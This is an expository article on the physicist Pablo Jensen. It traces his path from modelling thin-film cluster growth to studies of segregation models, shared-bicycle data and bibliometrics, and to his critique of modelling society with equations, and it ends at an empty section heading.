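# Pablo Jensen: from condensed-matter physics to modelling society

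## Training and early research on the growth of thin films and clusters

Pablo Jensen is a physicist in Lyon who first modelled how thin layers of matter grow, then turned to models of society and became a critic of attempts to describe society with equations. He is a research director at the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research, and works in the physics laboratory of the École normale supérieure (ENS) de Lyon. From 2007 to 2015 he also headed IXXI, a complex systems institute in the same city. ASTP, a European association for knowledge transfer, credits him with more than 100 publications, in journals ranging from *Reviews of Modern Physics* to the *British Journal of Sociology*. His early work on matter is relevant to his later work because it gave him a case in which a simple model agreed with a laboratory experiment.

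### Doctorate and first posts

Jensen received his doctorate from the University of Lyon in 1990, according to *Highlights 2012* (2012), a brochure from his present laboratory, the Laboratoire de Physique. His doctorate was in experimental condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. His motives were partly philosophical. In *An Ontology for Physicists' Laboratory Life*, he recalls the thrill of reading Bertrand Russell's *My Philosophical Development* as a student and says he was one of those who came to physics to find out what the world is really like.

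In September 1990 he took up a CNRS post in a materials physics department at Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1. He won the CNRS bronze medal in 1992 and still listed that department as his affiliation in 1999. By 2005 he was a research director at ENS Lyon.

The department worked on clusters, which are particles of a few to several thousand atoms that a beam deposits whole on a surface. Clusters interested physicists because they are intermediate in size between a single atom and a bulk solid, but their properties are not simply an average of the two. The colour of some materials changes with cluster size, and a few extra atoms can shift a cluster's melting point by tens of degrees. The electronics industry, meanwhile, needed to control ever thinner layers.

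In *Le savoir des physiciens* (2011), Jensen gave a less tidy account of his part in this research than the published papers do. The Lyon group could not watch a layer of clusters form, so it deposited metal clusters on a glass plate between two electrodes and waited for a current to pass. At first the layer seemed to build up like snow on a pavement. In percolation, a standard model of random covering, a continuous path forms across the surface once 59% of it is covered. The group used this to predict fairly well how much metal it needed before the current jumped, and published the result in 1992. Further experiments then showed that the amount depended strongly on the flux, the rate at which clusters arrived, whereas heavier snow covers a pavement sooner but with the same number of flakes. The clusters might have moved after landing, oxidised, or merged like drops of water, but nobody knew.

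Jensen took the puzzle to Boston University in January 1993, for a postdoctoral year in Gene Stanley's group, where he wanted to learn numerical modelling, then little used in France. He chose to test whether the movement of clusters could explain it. He admits that he did so partly because movement was easy to program, and that a scientist who wants to publish takes the easiest route. Specialists thought the idea unlikely, since a particle of thousands of atoms should stay where it lands. The programming took four months, and he admits in a note to *Le savoir des physiciens* that the first version crashed when three moving clusters met at once, a rare event he had not foreseen. When the program finally ran, the hypothesis failed, because movement raised the amount of metal needed only very slightly.

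Jensen e-mailed some of the simulated pictures to Lyon anyway. Alain Hoareau, who led the team there, noticed that they looked strikingly like microscope images of antimony clusters on crystalline graphite that a doctoral student, Laurent Bardotti, had made a few weeks earlier. Bardotti had chosen graphite because it is smooth, but it also holds clusters so weakly that they can move across it. The team dropped the question about the current and investigated the resemblance. Meanwhile, a Swiss group had obtained similar pictures with single atoms, a much more common technique, which widened the audience for the model. A short account appeared in *Nature* in 1994, a detailed one in *Physical Review B* the same year, and the evidence for fast-moving antimony clusters in *Physical Review Letters* in 1995.

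### How clusters form islands

Jensen brought this work together in a long 1999 review, *Growth of nanostructures by cluster deposition*. He wrote it largely to help experimentalists work out from their micrographs what had happened on the surface, and he offered them his simulation programs for free.

The review describes growth as the result of a few processes. Clusters land at random places on the surface. Their kinetic energy, a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, is far below the energy that binds an atom to the cluster, so they stay in one piece. Each cluster then diffuses over the surface in a random walk. When two clusters meet, they start an island. So many atoms touch at the contact that a cluster never detaches, which makes growth simpler to model than in the deposition of single atoms. At low temperature the clusters stay side by side and the island spreads in branches,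 while at higher temperature they merge into a larger, rounder particle. A cluster can also evaporate from the surface before it meets anything, or become trapped in a defect.

In the simplest case, with no evaporation and no defects, the number of islands rises quickly at first because newly deposited clusters mostly meet each other. After islands cover about 0.1% of the surface, a moving cluster is more likely to hit an existing island, and new islands form more slowly. At about 15% coverage, neighbouring islands begin to touch and their number falls. The peak, called the saturation density, is the quantity to measure. Fast clusters produce fewer, larger islands than slow ones because they reach an existing island before they can form a new one.

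No computer could follow this atom by atom. Atoms vibrate in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas a beam typically needs a second or more to lay down one layer, a gap of thirteen powers of ten. Jensen therefore used kinetic Monte Carlo simulation, which leaves out the vibrations and keeps only the events that change the layer, each with its own average rate. The surface becomes a grid of L × L sites, each the size of one cluster. Three quantities set the rates:

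- F, the flux, in clusters per site per second;
- τ, the time a cluster takes to move by its own diameter;
- τₑ, the average time before a cluster evaporates.

If a fraction ρ of the sites holds a lone cluster, then over the whole grid clusters land at the rate FL², hop at ρL²/τ and evaporate at ρL²/τₑ. The program randomly chooses one of these three events, with probability proportional to its rate. It picks a site or a lone cluster at random, carries out the event, and checks whether two clusters now touch; if they do, they join an island and stop moving. It then advances the clock by one divided by the sum of the rates, updates the count of lone clusters, and repeats the process. Every draw changes the layer, whereas a simpler program that picked a cluster first and then tested whether it moved during a tiny interval would spend most of its time on clusters that stayed put. Jensen could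 run grids of 4000 by 4000 sites in a few hours.

### From an island count to a cluster's mobility

For branching islands, without evaporation, the simulations and the theory agree on a relation between the saturation density N (islands per site), the flux and the diffusion time:

N = 0.53 × (Fτ)^0.36

The usual measure of mobility, the diffusion coefficient D, follows from τ and the cluster's diameter d:

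D = d²/(4τ)

Experimentalists use these formulas in reverse, to calculate how fast clusters move from the density of islands in a micrograph. To illustrate with round numbers, if the clusters are 5 nanometres across, the flux is 0.01 clusters per site per second, and there is one island for every thousand sites, then N = 0.001. Dividing N by 0.53 gives (Fτ)^0.36 ≈ 0.0019, hence Fτ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing by the flux gives τ ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ seconds, the time a cluster takes to move by its own width, and D is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸ cm² per second.

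For antimony clusters of about 2300 atoms on graphite, Jensen reports measured diffusion coefficients of around 10⁻⁸ cm² per second at room temperature, comparable to those of single atoms. If the clusters could move only by shifting their atoms one at a time, the figure would be nearer 10⁻¹⁷. In his 2011 account, he says they moved millions of times faster than physicists had believed.

The exponent is small, so the island count varies slowly with mobility. An error of a factor of two in the count therefore becomes an error of a factor of about seven in τ. Jensen also warns that small islands may drift, and that overlooking this can lead to misjudging D by a factor of ten or more. These errors are large by the standards of most physics, but far too small to account for the result for antimony on graphite.

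The review also covers a harder case, antimony clusters of only 36 atoms deposited on disordered carbon. The number of islands peaked after 1.8 layers' worth of material had been deposited, against 0.15 for the large clusters on graphite. Jensen inferred that many of the small clusters were evaporating. With a flux of 0.006 clusters per site per second, his fit gave Fτ = 10⁻⁵, so τ was about two thousandths of a second and D about 2 × 10⁻¹² cm² per second. A cluster travelled about 6 nanometres before it left the surface, and only a fifth of the deposited material remained at the peak. Other researchers had argued that more of it stuck. Jensen then tried a second fit, with rounder islands and half the material retained, and D rose to 8 × 10⁻¹² cm² per second. He concluded that the order of magnitude was reliable and claimed no greater precision.

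Gold clusters of about 250 atoms hardly moved on a crystal of common salt, where their diffusion coefficient was at most about 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per second. The same clusters seemed very mobile on graphite, although this result is less certain because the laser source delivered them in short bursts, and diffusion times that differed by up to a hundredfold could produce the same number of islands. Jensen attributes the difference in mobility to how closely the atomic spacing of the cluster matches that of the surface. If the spacings are the same, the cluster's atoms all settle into hollows in the surface together, and the cluster locks in place. If the spacings differ, some atoms are climbing while others descend, and no position holds the cluster firmly. In simulations that tracked individual atoms, a 10% difference in spacing raised the diffusion coefficient by several orders of magnitude. Those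 simulations used idealised atoms to show the general mechanism, so they support the explanation but do not confirm it for gold or antimony.

### What made the model dependable

A close match between two pictures would have proved little, because, as Jensen himself says, many combinations of processes can reproduce the same experiment if there are enough processes to adjust. For the large antimony clusters on graphite, however, there was very little to adjust. Any process that took much longer than depositing a layer could be ignored, which for clusters ruled out many processes, such as climbing on top of an island or breaking away from one. The experimentalists set and measured the flux, and they measured the size of the clusters in flight with a mass spectrometer. In principle they could also check evaporation by comparing the amount of material left on the surface with the amount sent,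 which left the diffusion time as the only unknown.

With that single unknown, the model reproduced the branching shapes, and the early peak in the number of islands was consistent with little evaporation from the surface. The model also matched the change in island density when the team varied the flux. This is evidence against islands forming on defects, because their density would then stay roughly the same whatever the flux. To test whether the clusters were sliding on the momentum of their arrival instead of diffusing, the team tilted the graphite by 30 degrees. Sliding clusters should have produced lopsided islands, but the islands were the same as before. Sliding also could not easily explain why the density changed so much with the temperature of the surface.

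This work required clean, flat graphite, which Bardotti could reproduce only after a period of trial and error. He peeled the graphite with adhesive tape and heated it to 500 degrees for hours, producing defect-free terraces about a micrometre wide, and kept it under vacuum. In Jensen's view, building a suitable model was easier than running experiments so controlled that reality resembled the model. He later made this point the core of an argument about why physics succeeds.

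Jensen acknowledges that this selection had drawbacks. Pascal Lécaille, an anthropologist of science who spent time in the laboratory, noticed that Bardotti sorted his results into two binders, labelled "useful" and "bin". The "useful" binder held whatever might one day be compared with a simulation. The puzzle that had sent Jensen to Boston in effect ended up in the "bin" binder. The link between flux and current was still unexplained in 2011, and by his own account the group's papers had attributed it to oxidation without much proof. Deposits on glass and on disordered carbon also remained poorly understood, which is a reason to rely less on the figures for the 36-atom clusters than on those for graphite.

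### Science cafés and a book on everyday matter

While doing this research, Jensen also began to work with the public. In 1997 he founded the French science cafés, where people meet to discuss science, according to the publisher's note on his book *Your Life in Numbers* (2021). ASTP adds that he twice ran national projects for the CNRS, one on dialogue between science and society in physics and mathematics.

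His first popular book, *Des atomes dans mon café crème* ("Atoms in my coffee with cream"), was published by Seuil in Paris in 2001. The biographical note to Jensen's *The Misery and Splendours of Sociophysics* (2014) gives 2004, the date of the edition in Seuil's Points Sciences series. By 2021 the book had sold more than 11,000 copies. It starts with questions from the kitchen, such as why whisked egg white makes a firm foam, why butter and chocolate melt when heated and then burn or blacken, and where flour and mashed potato belong among solids and liquids. The subtitle is a question about whether physics can explain everything. These materials make it hard to answer yes, since people have handled them for centuries, while the physics of matter was only about fifty years old when Jensen wrote *Quelles sciences (de la matière) pour demain ?* (2005), as he pointed out there. He wrote that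 paper for the Lyon metropolitan authority and proposed ways for citizens to take part in discussions about research. Jensen had once taken atoms for the deep reality of matter. In *Quand un sociologue révèle à un physicien ce que sont les atomes* (2024), he credits the sociologist Bruno Latour with persuading him that they are the particular way in which physicists have tamed matter so as to describe it mathematically and control it from the laboratory.

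## Simple models and large data sets in the study of society

Jensen turned to social questions in the early 2000s. In *Why Society Cannot Be Modeled*, a 2018 interview for CNRS News, he said he had spent 15 years studying social phenomena with the tools of theoretical physics. One of his first subjects was shops. In *A network-based prediction of retail stores commercial categories and optimal locations* (2006), he used the locations of stores in 55 trades in Lyon to measure which trades attract or repel each other, by analogy with magnetic forces between atoms. Clothes shops tend to gather, whereas bakeries spread out. He grouped the trades using only these locations, and the groups closely match the US Department of Labor's classification. He then used them to build an index of promising sites for new shops.

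### A complex systems institute in Lyon

The shop project was one of several at IXXI in December 2007, when Le Monde's *Les sciences s'allient pour modéliser la complexité* (2007) described the institute, then a year old. IXXI brought together 220 researchers, among them physicists, economists, linguists and doctors, who would otherwise hardly have met. They studied subjects such as leukaemia, hospital infections and urban transport, where many interacting parts produce behaviour that traditional mathematical models cannot describe. The institute's partners gave it €300,000, while the Santa Fe Institute in the United States, the reference in the field, had $7 million a year. IXXI's director at the time, the computer scientist Michel Morvan, admitted that eight projects in ten might lead nowhere. ASTP dates Jensen's term from 2007, so either he took over in the last days of that year or the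 date is slightly wrong.

Under Jensen, IXXI had more than 200 scientists from seven institutions. He created a master's programme at ENS de Lyon, "Modeling Complex Systems", and ran it from 2008 to 2015. ENS de Lyon's later description, *Institut rhônalpin des Systèmes Complexes*, presents it as a second-year option for students of mathematics, computer science, physics and biology. The institute holds seminars, hosts research teams and offers small grants twice a year for new projects in any discipline.

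Complex systems had no settled definition, even at an institute devoted to them. In *Edgar Morin, aux risques d'une pensée libre* (2011), an issue of the journal *Hermès* about the sociologist Edgar Morin, Jensen and five co-authors proposed defining the field by its questions instead of its objects. They called an approach "complex" if it seeks to understand how interactions between small units create a unit on a larger scale. One difficulty they saw was that the larger unit often changes the smaller ones, and they asked what a human being is outside society.

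### Schelling's model of segregation

The economist Thomas Schelling had studied one such question in 1971, whether segregated neighbourhoods must come from a wish to live apart. *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents* (Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor, 2018) describes his model, which has two types of agents on a line or a grid that represents a residential area. On the grid, an agent's neighbours are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares. An agent with too few neighbours of its own type moves somewhere better. From a random start, the moves lead to strong segregation, even if every agent would be content in a mixed area.

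This happens because each agent considers only its own situation. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) points out that a move can increase the number of unhappy agents, since it changes the surroundings of the agent's old and new neighbours. Some of these unhappy agents then move too. Segregation on a map therefore does not prove that the residents wanted it.

Researchers had mostly studied such models by running them on a computer. Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, a paper in *PNAS* with Jensen as a co-author, solved a version of the model exactly. To do so they simplified it. Their city has many blocks with H flats each, and everyone in a block has the same neighbours. At first there is only one type of agent, and an agent's satisfaction u depends on ρ, the fraction of flats in its block that have an occupant:

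u = 2ρ, if ρ is at most 1/2

u = m + 2(1 − m)(1 − ρ), if ρ is above 1/2

Satisfaction is highest, at 1, in a half-full block. It falls to 0 in an empty block and to m in a full one. A half-full block represents the mixed neighbourhood that everyone prefers. "Segregation" here means that agents crowd into some blocks and leave others empty.

At each step the program picks an agent and a vacant flat in another block at random. The agent then weighs the move by the quantity

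C = Δu + α(ΔU − Δu)

where Δu is the change in its own satisfaction and ΔU the change in the total for the city. If there is no random noise in the decision, it moves only when C is positive. The parameter α works like a tax on the harm a move does to others. At α = 0 agents are purely selfish, and at α = 1 they consider only the total.

Physicists can usually predict where a system of particles will settle because the particles minimise a global quantity, the free energy. Selfish agents do not maximise total satisfaction, so this method did not seem to apply to them. Grauwin and colleagues found another quantity, which they called the link, that increases by exactly the agent's gain in satisfaction, Δu, whenever an agent moves. The link for a block is the sum of the satisfaction each resident would have on arrival if the residents entered one at a time, and the link for the city is the sum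 over all blocks. Selfish moves always raise the link, and the city settles where it cannot rise any further.

Two blocks of ten flats each show the effect when m = 0. One block has three residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.6, and the other has five, each with a satisfaction of 1. If a resident of the first block moves to the second, the second becomes 60% full and the mover's satisfaction rises from 0.6 to 0.8. But satisfaction drops from 0.6 to 0.4 for each of the two people left behind, and from 1 to 0.8 for each of the five new neighbours. Total satisfaction falls from 6.8 to 5.6. The two remaining residents then also gain by moving, one after the other.

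| Residents in each block | Mover's satisfaction | Total satisfaction | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | – | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 0 and 8 | 0.2 → 0.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Every mover gains 0.2, but the total falls by more than half, and no one can do better by moving back alone. With the tax, the first mover's calculation becomes C = 0.2 + α(−1.2 − 0.2), or 0.2 − 1.4α. C is negative once α exceeds 1/7, so the resident stays.

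The same thing happens in a large city. With 36 blocks of 100 flats, half of the flats occupied, and m = 0.5, selfish agents filled 20 blocks to 90% and left the other 16 empty. By the formula, their satisfaction was about 0.6, although all of them could have had 1. A little noise destabilises even a perfectly mixed city. If someone leaves a half-full block by chance, the rest become slightly less satisfied and more likely to leave, and the block empties.

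A half-full city switches from segregation to mixing at α = 1/(3 − 2m), which is 1/3 when m = 0. This surprised Grauwin and colleagues, since economists would expect the best outcome to require a full tax, α = 1, which makes movers pay for all the harm they cause. But at m = 0.8, when agents hardly mind crowding, the formulas give no improvement until α reaches 0.2.

Grauwin and colleagues relaxed some of the model's simplifications by repeating the simulations with two colours of agents, and again with each agent at the centre of its own neighbourhood. In both cases they still found segregation at α = 0 and mixing at α = 1. But they chose the satisfaction curve themselves, without measuring what residents want, whereas in Jensen's cluster work the experimenters could measure almost everything that entered the model. The geographer William Clark and the sociologist Mark Fossett had already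 objected to an earlier physical version of Schelling's model. According to *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (2019), they argued that such models add nothing to our understanding of the underlying social dynamics. Jensen partly agrees, writing on his web page *Toy models of social systems* that toy models are not very useful for understanding social reality but can help correct people's intuitions about it.

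### A few altruists

Nine years later, Jensen returned to the model in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018), which mixes a few complete altruists into a population of complete egoists instead of making everyone slightly considerate. An egoist moves only if its own satisfaction rises, and an altruist only if the city's total satisfaction rises. The city is 40% full, and m = 0.

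With egoists alone, the theory predicts blocks about 71% full and an average satisfaction of 0.586. In large cities, having less than 1% altruists in the population raised the average to the maximum of 1.

In the simulations, egoists at first crowd into some blocks as usual. Altruists leave these blocks because their departure benefits the many neighbours who stay, and they gather in a nearly empty block. Once that block is full enough to be more attractive than the crowded ones, egoists start moving in. When it passes half full, the altruists leave for another block and the process repeats. Each round relieves the crowded blocks a little, until all the occupied blocks are about half full. Jensen and colleagues call the effect catalytic because the altruists remain and can keep doing this indefinitely.

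The required share of altruists is roughly one divided by the number of blocks. In a city 40% full, it is 1.25 divided by that number, or about 3.5% for 36 blocks. Multiplying this share by the population gives enough altruists to half-fill one block, however large the city. In a city of 1000 blocks with 200 flats each, 100 altruists among 80,000 residents would be enough.

Jensen told CNRS News that the result was a negative one, because it showed how fragile Schelling's model is, and that some authors had relied on the model to conclude too hastily that segregation is unavoidable. He did not conclude that a few good neighbours could desegregate a real city. In CNRS slides for a 2019 talk, he wrote "Model not robust". His own result is fragile too. In *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* (2020), Su, Xiong and Zhang arranged the blocks in a star,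 with one block at the centre, and found that egoists alone could reach the best outcome and that adding altruists gradually lowered average satisfaction.

Both models therefore support only the conclusion that one cannot logically deduce individual racism from a city's segregation. Jensen and colleagues add that racism may still be one cause of segregation in some towns. Real people also anticipate what others will do, and they disagree about which outcome would be best for society.

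### Eleven million bicycle trips

Jensen also worked with records of what people had done. Lyon's shared bicycles, Vélo'v, came into service in May 2005, and the operator, JCDecaux, gave the researchers its data on all 11.6 million trips from 25 May 2005 to 12 December 2007. Each record contained the place and time of departure and arrival, and the distance from a counter on the bicycle. In *Characterizing the speed and paths of shared bicycles in Lyon*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2010) used these records to work out how people cycle in a city, since there had been little solid evidence about this.

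The average trip was 2.49 km and took 14.7 minutes. Speeds varied with the time of day:

- In the early morning on weekdays, when there was little traffic, the average peaked at 14.5 km/h.
- In the morning rush hour it was 13.5 km/h.
- On weekend afternoons it fell to about 10 km/h.
- The fastest tenth of riders reached 20 km/h.

The distances showed that many cyclists took shortcuts. Jensen and colleagues compared the length of each trip with the shortest car and walking routes between the same two stations, keeping only trips over 500 metres for which the car route was at least 200 metres longer than the walking route. Between 7 and 9 on weekday mornings, 68% of these bicycle trips were shorter than the car route, by 13% on average. Over all weekday hours, 61% were shorter. Lyon had almost no cycle tracks at the time, so most of these cyclists were probably riding on pavements, in bus lanes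 or the wrong way down one-way streets.

Allowing for shortcuts, the bicycles' rush-hour speed was equivalent to nearly 15 km/h by car. Jensen and colleagues concluded that bicycles are faster than cars in central Lyon, although a car at the top of the range they used, 10 to 15 km/h, would have kept up. The bicycle speeds are very reliable, but the car speeds came from studies of European city centres, not from Lyon.

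The records also contained no information about the riders. Speeds were consistently higher on Wednesday mornings, and Jensen and colleagues suggested that this was because more of the riders were men, since many women in France stayed at home with their children on Wednesdays. They presented this as speculation because they could not test it with the data.

The records did not contain the routes either. To map the number of bicycles on each street, which could help the city decide where to put cycle paths, Jensen and colleagues assumed that riders follow pedestrian routes. Later research in Toulouse partly supports this assumption. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on bike-sharing uses in two french towns* (2022) reports that when 125 riders described their trips, 88% matched the pedestrian route that mapping software proposed. The other 12% followed no clear logic, and the researchers decided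 not to rely on any assumption about routes. *Cyclists route choice modeling from trip duration data in urban areas* (2025) also reports gaps between the routes software suggests and those cyclists take. The street map is therefore a reasonable estimate, but less certain than the speeds and distances.

### Measuring science and scientists

Jensen also used large data sets to study his own profession. In *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008), Jensen, Rouquier and Croissant asked whether a formula could replace the committees that decide promotions at the CNRS. Their main candidate was the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed it in 2005 as an unbiased way to compare people competing for the same resources.

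The hard part was attributing papers to the right people. Jensen and colleagues started with 6900 CNRS researchers, leaving out the social sciences and high-energy physics. They searched a publications database for each name and discarded records that looked wrong, such as those with a first paper before the age of 21 or after 30. This left 3659 researchers. The share of women fell from 29.6% to 24.9%, probably because women who had changed their name on marriage were harder to trace in the database.

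Among the researchers who remained, 586 had applied between 2004 and 2006 to become research directors, and 179 had succeeded. Jensen and colleagues ranked the applicants in each discipline by h-index and hypothetically promoted those at the top. This selected 48% of the researchers whom the committees had promoted. Ranking by number of citations selected 46%, and ranking by number of papers selected 42%, while a random draw would have selected 30%. The h-index was therefore informative, but using it automatically would have changed about half the promotions. The study cannot show whether the committees or the ranking made the better choice where they differed. The committees may have recognised qualities that citations do not measure, or they may have favoured their friends.

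Jensen used the same database to test a prejudice that concerned him directly as the founder of the science cafés. Many scientists regard outreach as a job for those who are not good enough at research. Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, found that researchers active in popularisation published slightly more than average, 2.38 papers a year against 2.28. This does not show that outreach improves research. Outreach made almost no difference to their careers.

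A third study concerned complex systems science itself. Some of the field's founders had hoped to find principles that would apply to any system, whatever its parts. In *Complex Systems Science* (2012), Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues looked for signs of such principles in about 215,000 articles selected by keyword. They linked articles that cited the same works and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. The work that connected the most groups was *Numerical Recipes*, a series of books of computer routines, and most of the others that ranked high were mathematical handbooks or tools for data analysis. Several works on self-organisation, the appearance of large-scale order from local interactions, also ranked high, but Grauwin and colleagues regard self-organisation as an approach rather than a predictive theory.

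Disciplines met in small specialised areas, which Grauwin and colleagues call "trading zones", a term from the historian of science Peter Galison. The analysis of data from DNA chips, for example, accounted for only 2.3% of the papers on neural networks but 46.3% of the links between that field and biology. Shared references show that two fields use the same tools but not how they use them, and a different choice of keywords would have changed which papers counted as complex systems science. Still, Jensen and his colleagues found little trace of the universal theory that might have justified a complex systems institute like the one he directed.

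### Starting from associations

In Schelling's model and its successors, individuals with one or two fixed traits interact, and a structure emerges from their interactions. In the early 2010s Jensen worked on an alternative with Bruno Latour's team at Sciences Po in Paris. Latour, Jensen and colleagues presented it in *The Whole is Always Smaller Than Its Parts* (2012), which won the *British Journal of Sociology*'s annual award for 2014. They cited Jensen's own 2009 paper as an example of the approach they wanted to replace.

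Latour and colleagues accept that the usual approach, which reduces individuals to a few traits, works in some situations. A model in which each spectator is excitable, active or passive can reproduce a Mexican wave in a stadium, and similar models help with queues and traffic jams. But people spend little of their lives in such situations. Researchers once had good reason to simplify individuals this way, because they could not collect much information about each one. Digital databases have changed that, and Latour and colleagues ask why anyone should strip people of their attributes only to rebuild complexity afterwards.

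Their alternative comes from Gabriel Tarde, a late nineteenth-century French sociologist. Suppose someone looks up an unknown academic, "Hervé C.", on the web. The searcher starts with only a name, then learns where he teaches, where he took his doctorate and what he has written on voting. The longer this list grows, the more exactly it identifies him. Clicking on his business school then produces a list of its academics, including him. The person is defined by his associations and the school by its members, so the searcher never has to move from individuals to a separate level called "society". Tarde called such an entity, seen through its links to all the others, a monad.

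This explains why the paper's title describes the whole as smaller than its parts. A school, a discipline or any other group consists of the few attributes that many profiles share, and each profile contains much more than those.

Latour and colleagues tried the idea on scientific articles with the keyword "self-organization". They depicted 18 articles from 1991 as overlapping sets of authors, keywords and institutions, all sharing that keyword. They then followed the keyword from 1990 to 2009 in five-year periods. In the 1990s it was mainly associated with neural networks, and in the 2000s with the growth of nanostructures, Jensen's old subject. Most of the authors and references changed, but never all at once, and this gradual replacement gave the topic its continuity without the need for a fixed core.

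The method gives up prediction in exchange for description, as Latour and colleagues acknowledge. They also say it fails in some cases, because some things, such as the atoms of a gas, are interchangeable, some data must stay private for ethical reasons, and many databases describe society crudely or unequally. Another limitation is that a count of shared attributes does not capture a business school's power to hire or dismiss Hervé C., which does not depend on how often either name appears in the data. This is a problem for their claim that an institution differs from a person only in appearing more often.

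One of the co-authors, Dominique Boullier, later criticised how Latour's laboratory, the Médialab, had put its ideas into practice. In *Médialab stories* (2018), he argued that it had mostly used maps of web links to analyse social positions, and so could not explain how ideas spread. The maps of "self-organization" have a similar weakness. They show what surrounded the keyword in each period, but not how it passed from one scientist to the next.

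## The 2018 book and its case against putting society into equations

Jensen was still building social models when he began to criticise them in public. In *Misère et splendeurs de la sociophysique*, a short essay on the use of physics to study society, Jensen (2014) admitted that the physicists who do this can be irritating. One had written in *Le Monde* to explain several very close elections with elegant but totally unrealistic models.

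Jensen still asked for some patience with physicists who try to put society into equations, citing a nineteenth-century precedent. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quételet tried all sorts of equations on social data. He noticed that the number of suicides in a country hardly changed from year to year, and concluded that individual unpredictability always cancels out in large groups. Although his evidence was weak, the idea influenced Émile Durkheim and so contributed to the birth of sociology. It also inspired the physicist James Clerk Maxwell to describe a gas through averages over its atoms. Even so, Jensen preferred projects in which physicists work closely with social scientists.

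Five years later, Jensen (2019) was less patient. In *The politics of physicists' social models*, he counted about 800 articles a year on social or economic subjects in physics journals, ten times as many as in 2000. Most presented simple models, with far more theory than evidence. Physicists trust such models because the large-scale behaviour of many materials does not depend on microscopic details. Jensen thinks the hope that this also holds for society has led to little.

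His main example is a model by the physicists Rémi Louf and Marc Barthélemy, which explains why large cities have several centres of employment. Each resident chooses the centre that offers the best compromise between salary and travel cost. In a small city, everyone goes to the centre with the highest wages. As the population grows, traffic slows the journey, so some residents choose closer centres with slightly lower wages. The model fits data on 9000 US cities, but it assumes that residents choose their homes at random and that there is no public transport. Firms may gather for other reasons, such as to exchange goods and information, and a model based on those reasons could fit the noisy data just as well.

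Jensen also objects to the politics of simple models. In these models, he argues, people cannot understand or change the collective result of their actions, so any improvement has to come from an outside researcher or government. This is more convincing as a warning than as a general rule, because residents can also use a model, for example to see why their separate choices leave everyone worse off.

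### Why physics works

Jensen had made the full argument in March 2018, in a book for general readers. *Pourquoi la société ne se laisse pas mettre en équations* ("Why society won't let itself be put into equations"; Jensen, 2018) was partly a response to projects such as FuturICT. Hundreds of European researchers had proposed to simulate all of world society and feed the simulation billions of measurements every second. They hoped to uncover the "hidden laws" of society, and their proposal reached the last six in a competition for €1 billion of European funding. Jensen begins by asking what makes the laws of nature reliable.

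His answer is the laboratory, and he regards Galileo's inclined plane as the first one. By rolling balls down a slope, Galileo turned free fall into a motion he could record, repeat and attribute to a single cause. According to Startup-Book's *Why society cannot be put into equations by Pablo Jensen*, a reader's review of the book, Galileo never published his data because he did not understand why they looked wrong. A rolling ball puts two-sevenths of its energy into rotation, so it travels at √(5/7), or about 0.85, of the speed of a ball that slides without friction, and Galileo's results appeared to be off by close to this factor.

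Jensen compares physicists' work to taming a tiger. A circus tiger is a real tiger and will not do just anything, but it jumps through a hoop very differently from how it jumps in the jungle. Physicists likewise select part of what nature can do and make it repeatable, often at great expense. For example, researchers at Bell calculated how semiconductor amplifiers should behave, but the devices failed until the researchers could make the material extremely pure.

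Weather forecasting seems to contradict this, since it succeeds even though nobody can put the atmosphere in a laboratory. Forecasts are more accurate than simply predicting that tomorrow will be like today, or that it will match the 30-year average for the date. Jensen attributes their success to strong institutions that standardise observations, and to the conservation of energy and momentum, which holds everywhere and at all times.

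His slides in CNRS's *Méthodes numériques en physique et en sciences sociales* explain how conservation laws help weather forecasters fill gaps in their data. In the 2000s, global models divided the atmosphere into five million cubes but had only 50,000 observations. Forecasters had first filled the empty cubes with averages from the nearest stations. Later they ran several simulations from different starting conditions, calculated what the stations should record in each run, and favoured the runs closest to the real measurements. Because every run obeys the conservation laws, the values in the empty cubes are at least physically consistent with the rest.

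### Why social models are fragile

Jensen finds no such framework in society because too many relations matter, those relations are unstable, and people react to predictions about them. A passage that Startup-Book quotes adds a fourth reason, the differences between individuals.

The number of relations is hard to manage because social causes often work only in combination, whereas forces simply add up. In an example from Jensen's paper, a strike may start when a new technology arrives while wages stagnate, or when a firm abolishes overtime and also outsources work. None of these four causes is enough alone, and none is necessary. The direction of an effect can also depend on other factors. According to slides from Jensen (2019), unemployment rises with age among people with a high level of education and falls among those with a low level.

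Jensen denies that people are "social atoms", units with fixed internal properties from which a modeller could calculate their behaviour, because social relations are unstable. Atoms suit such calculations because chemical reactions involve only their electrons. Breaking the nucleus would take far more energy, so oxygen remains oxygen through every reaction. He sees no comparable gap in people between what they do and what they are, since company, upbringing and circumstances keep changing both. Another review, Le Blog de Benari's *Numbers don't tell everything* (2018), cites an example from the book. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that young children could not count after they misjudged rows of four and five counters when the five were closer together. When another researcher used sweets, the children got it right.

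Modellers can always invent an inner property that produces the behaviour they have observed, but this explains nothing. Jensen compares it to the way Descartes's followers explained the sourness of lemons by tiny needles on "lemon atoms". Still, people without a fixed nucleus may be fairly predictable if their habits change slowly, and Jensen writes of the "strong viscosity" of social life. How stable people are therefore has to be measured.

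Drivers who hear that a road will be congested may take another, and the jam may never form. This reflexivity has no equivalent in meteorology, since a forecast of rain does not affect the rain.

One way to make people more predictable is to tame them. States did this in the nineteenth century by imposing fixed surnames, land registers and standard measures, which they needed to compile national statistics. A similar effort failed in Tanzania, which forced five million peasants onto large standardised farms between 1973 and 1976. The farms did not suit local conditions, and production collapsed. Jensen thinks China's "social credit" system, which rewards and punishes behaviour, may make people easier to predict. He does not want to help tame humans, at least not without their consent.

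### Growth, retweets and reoffending

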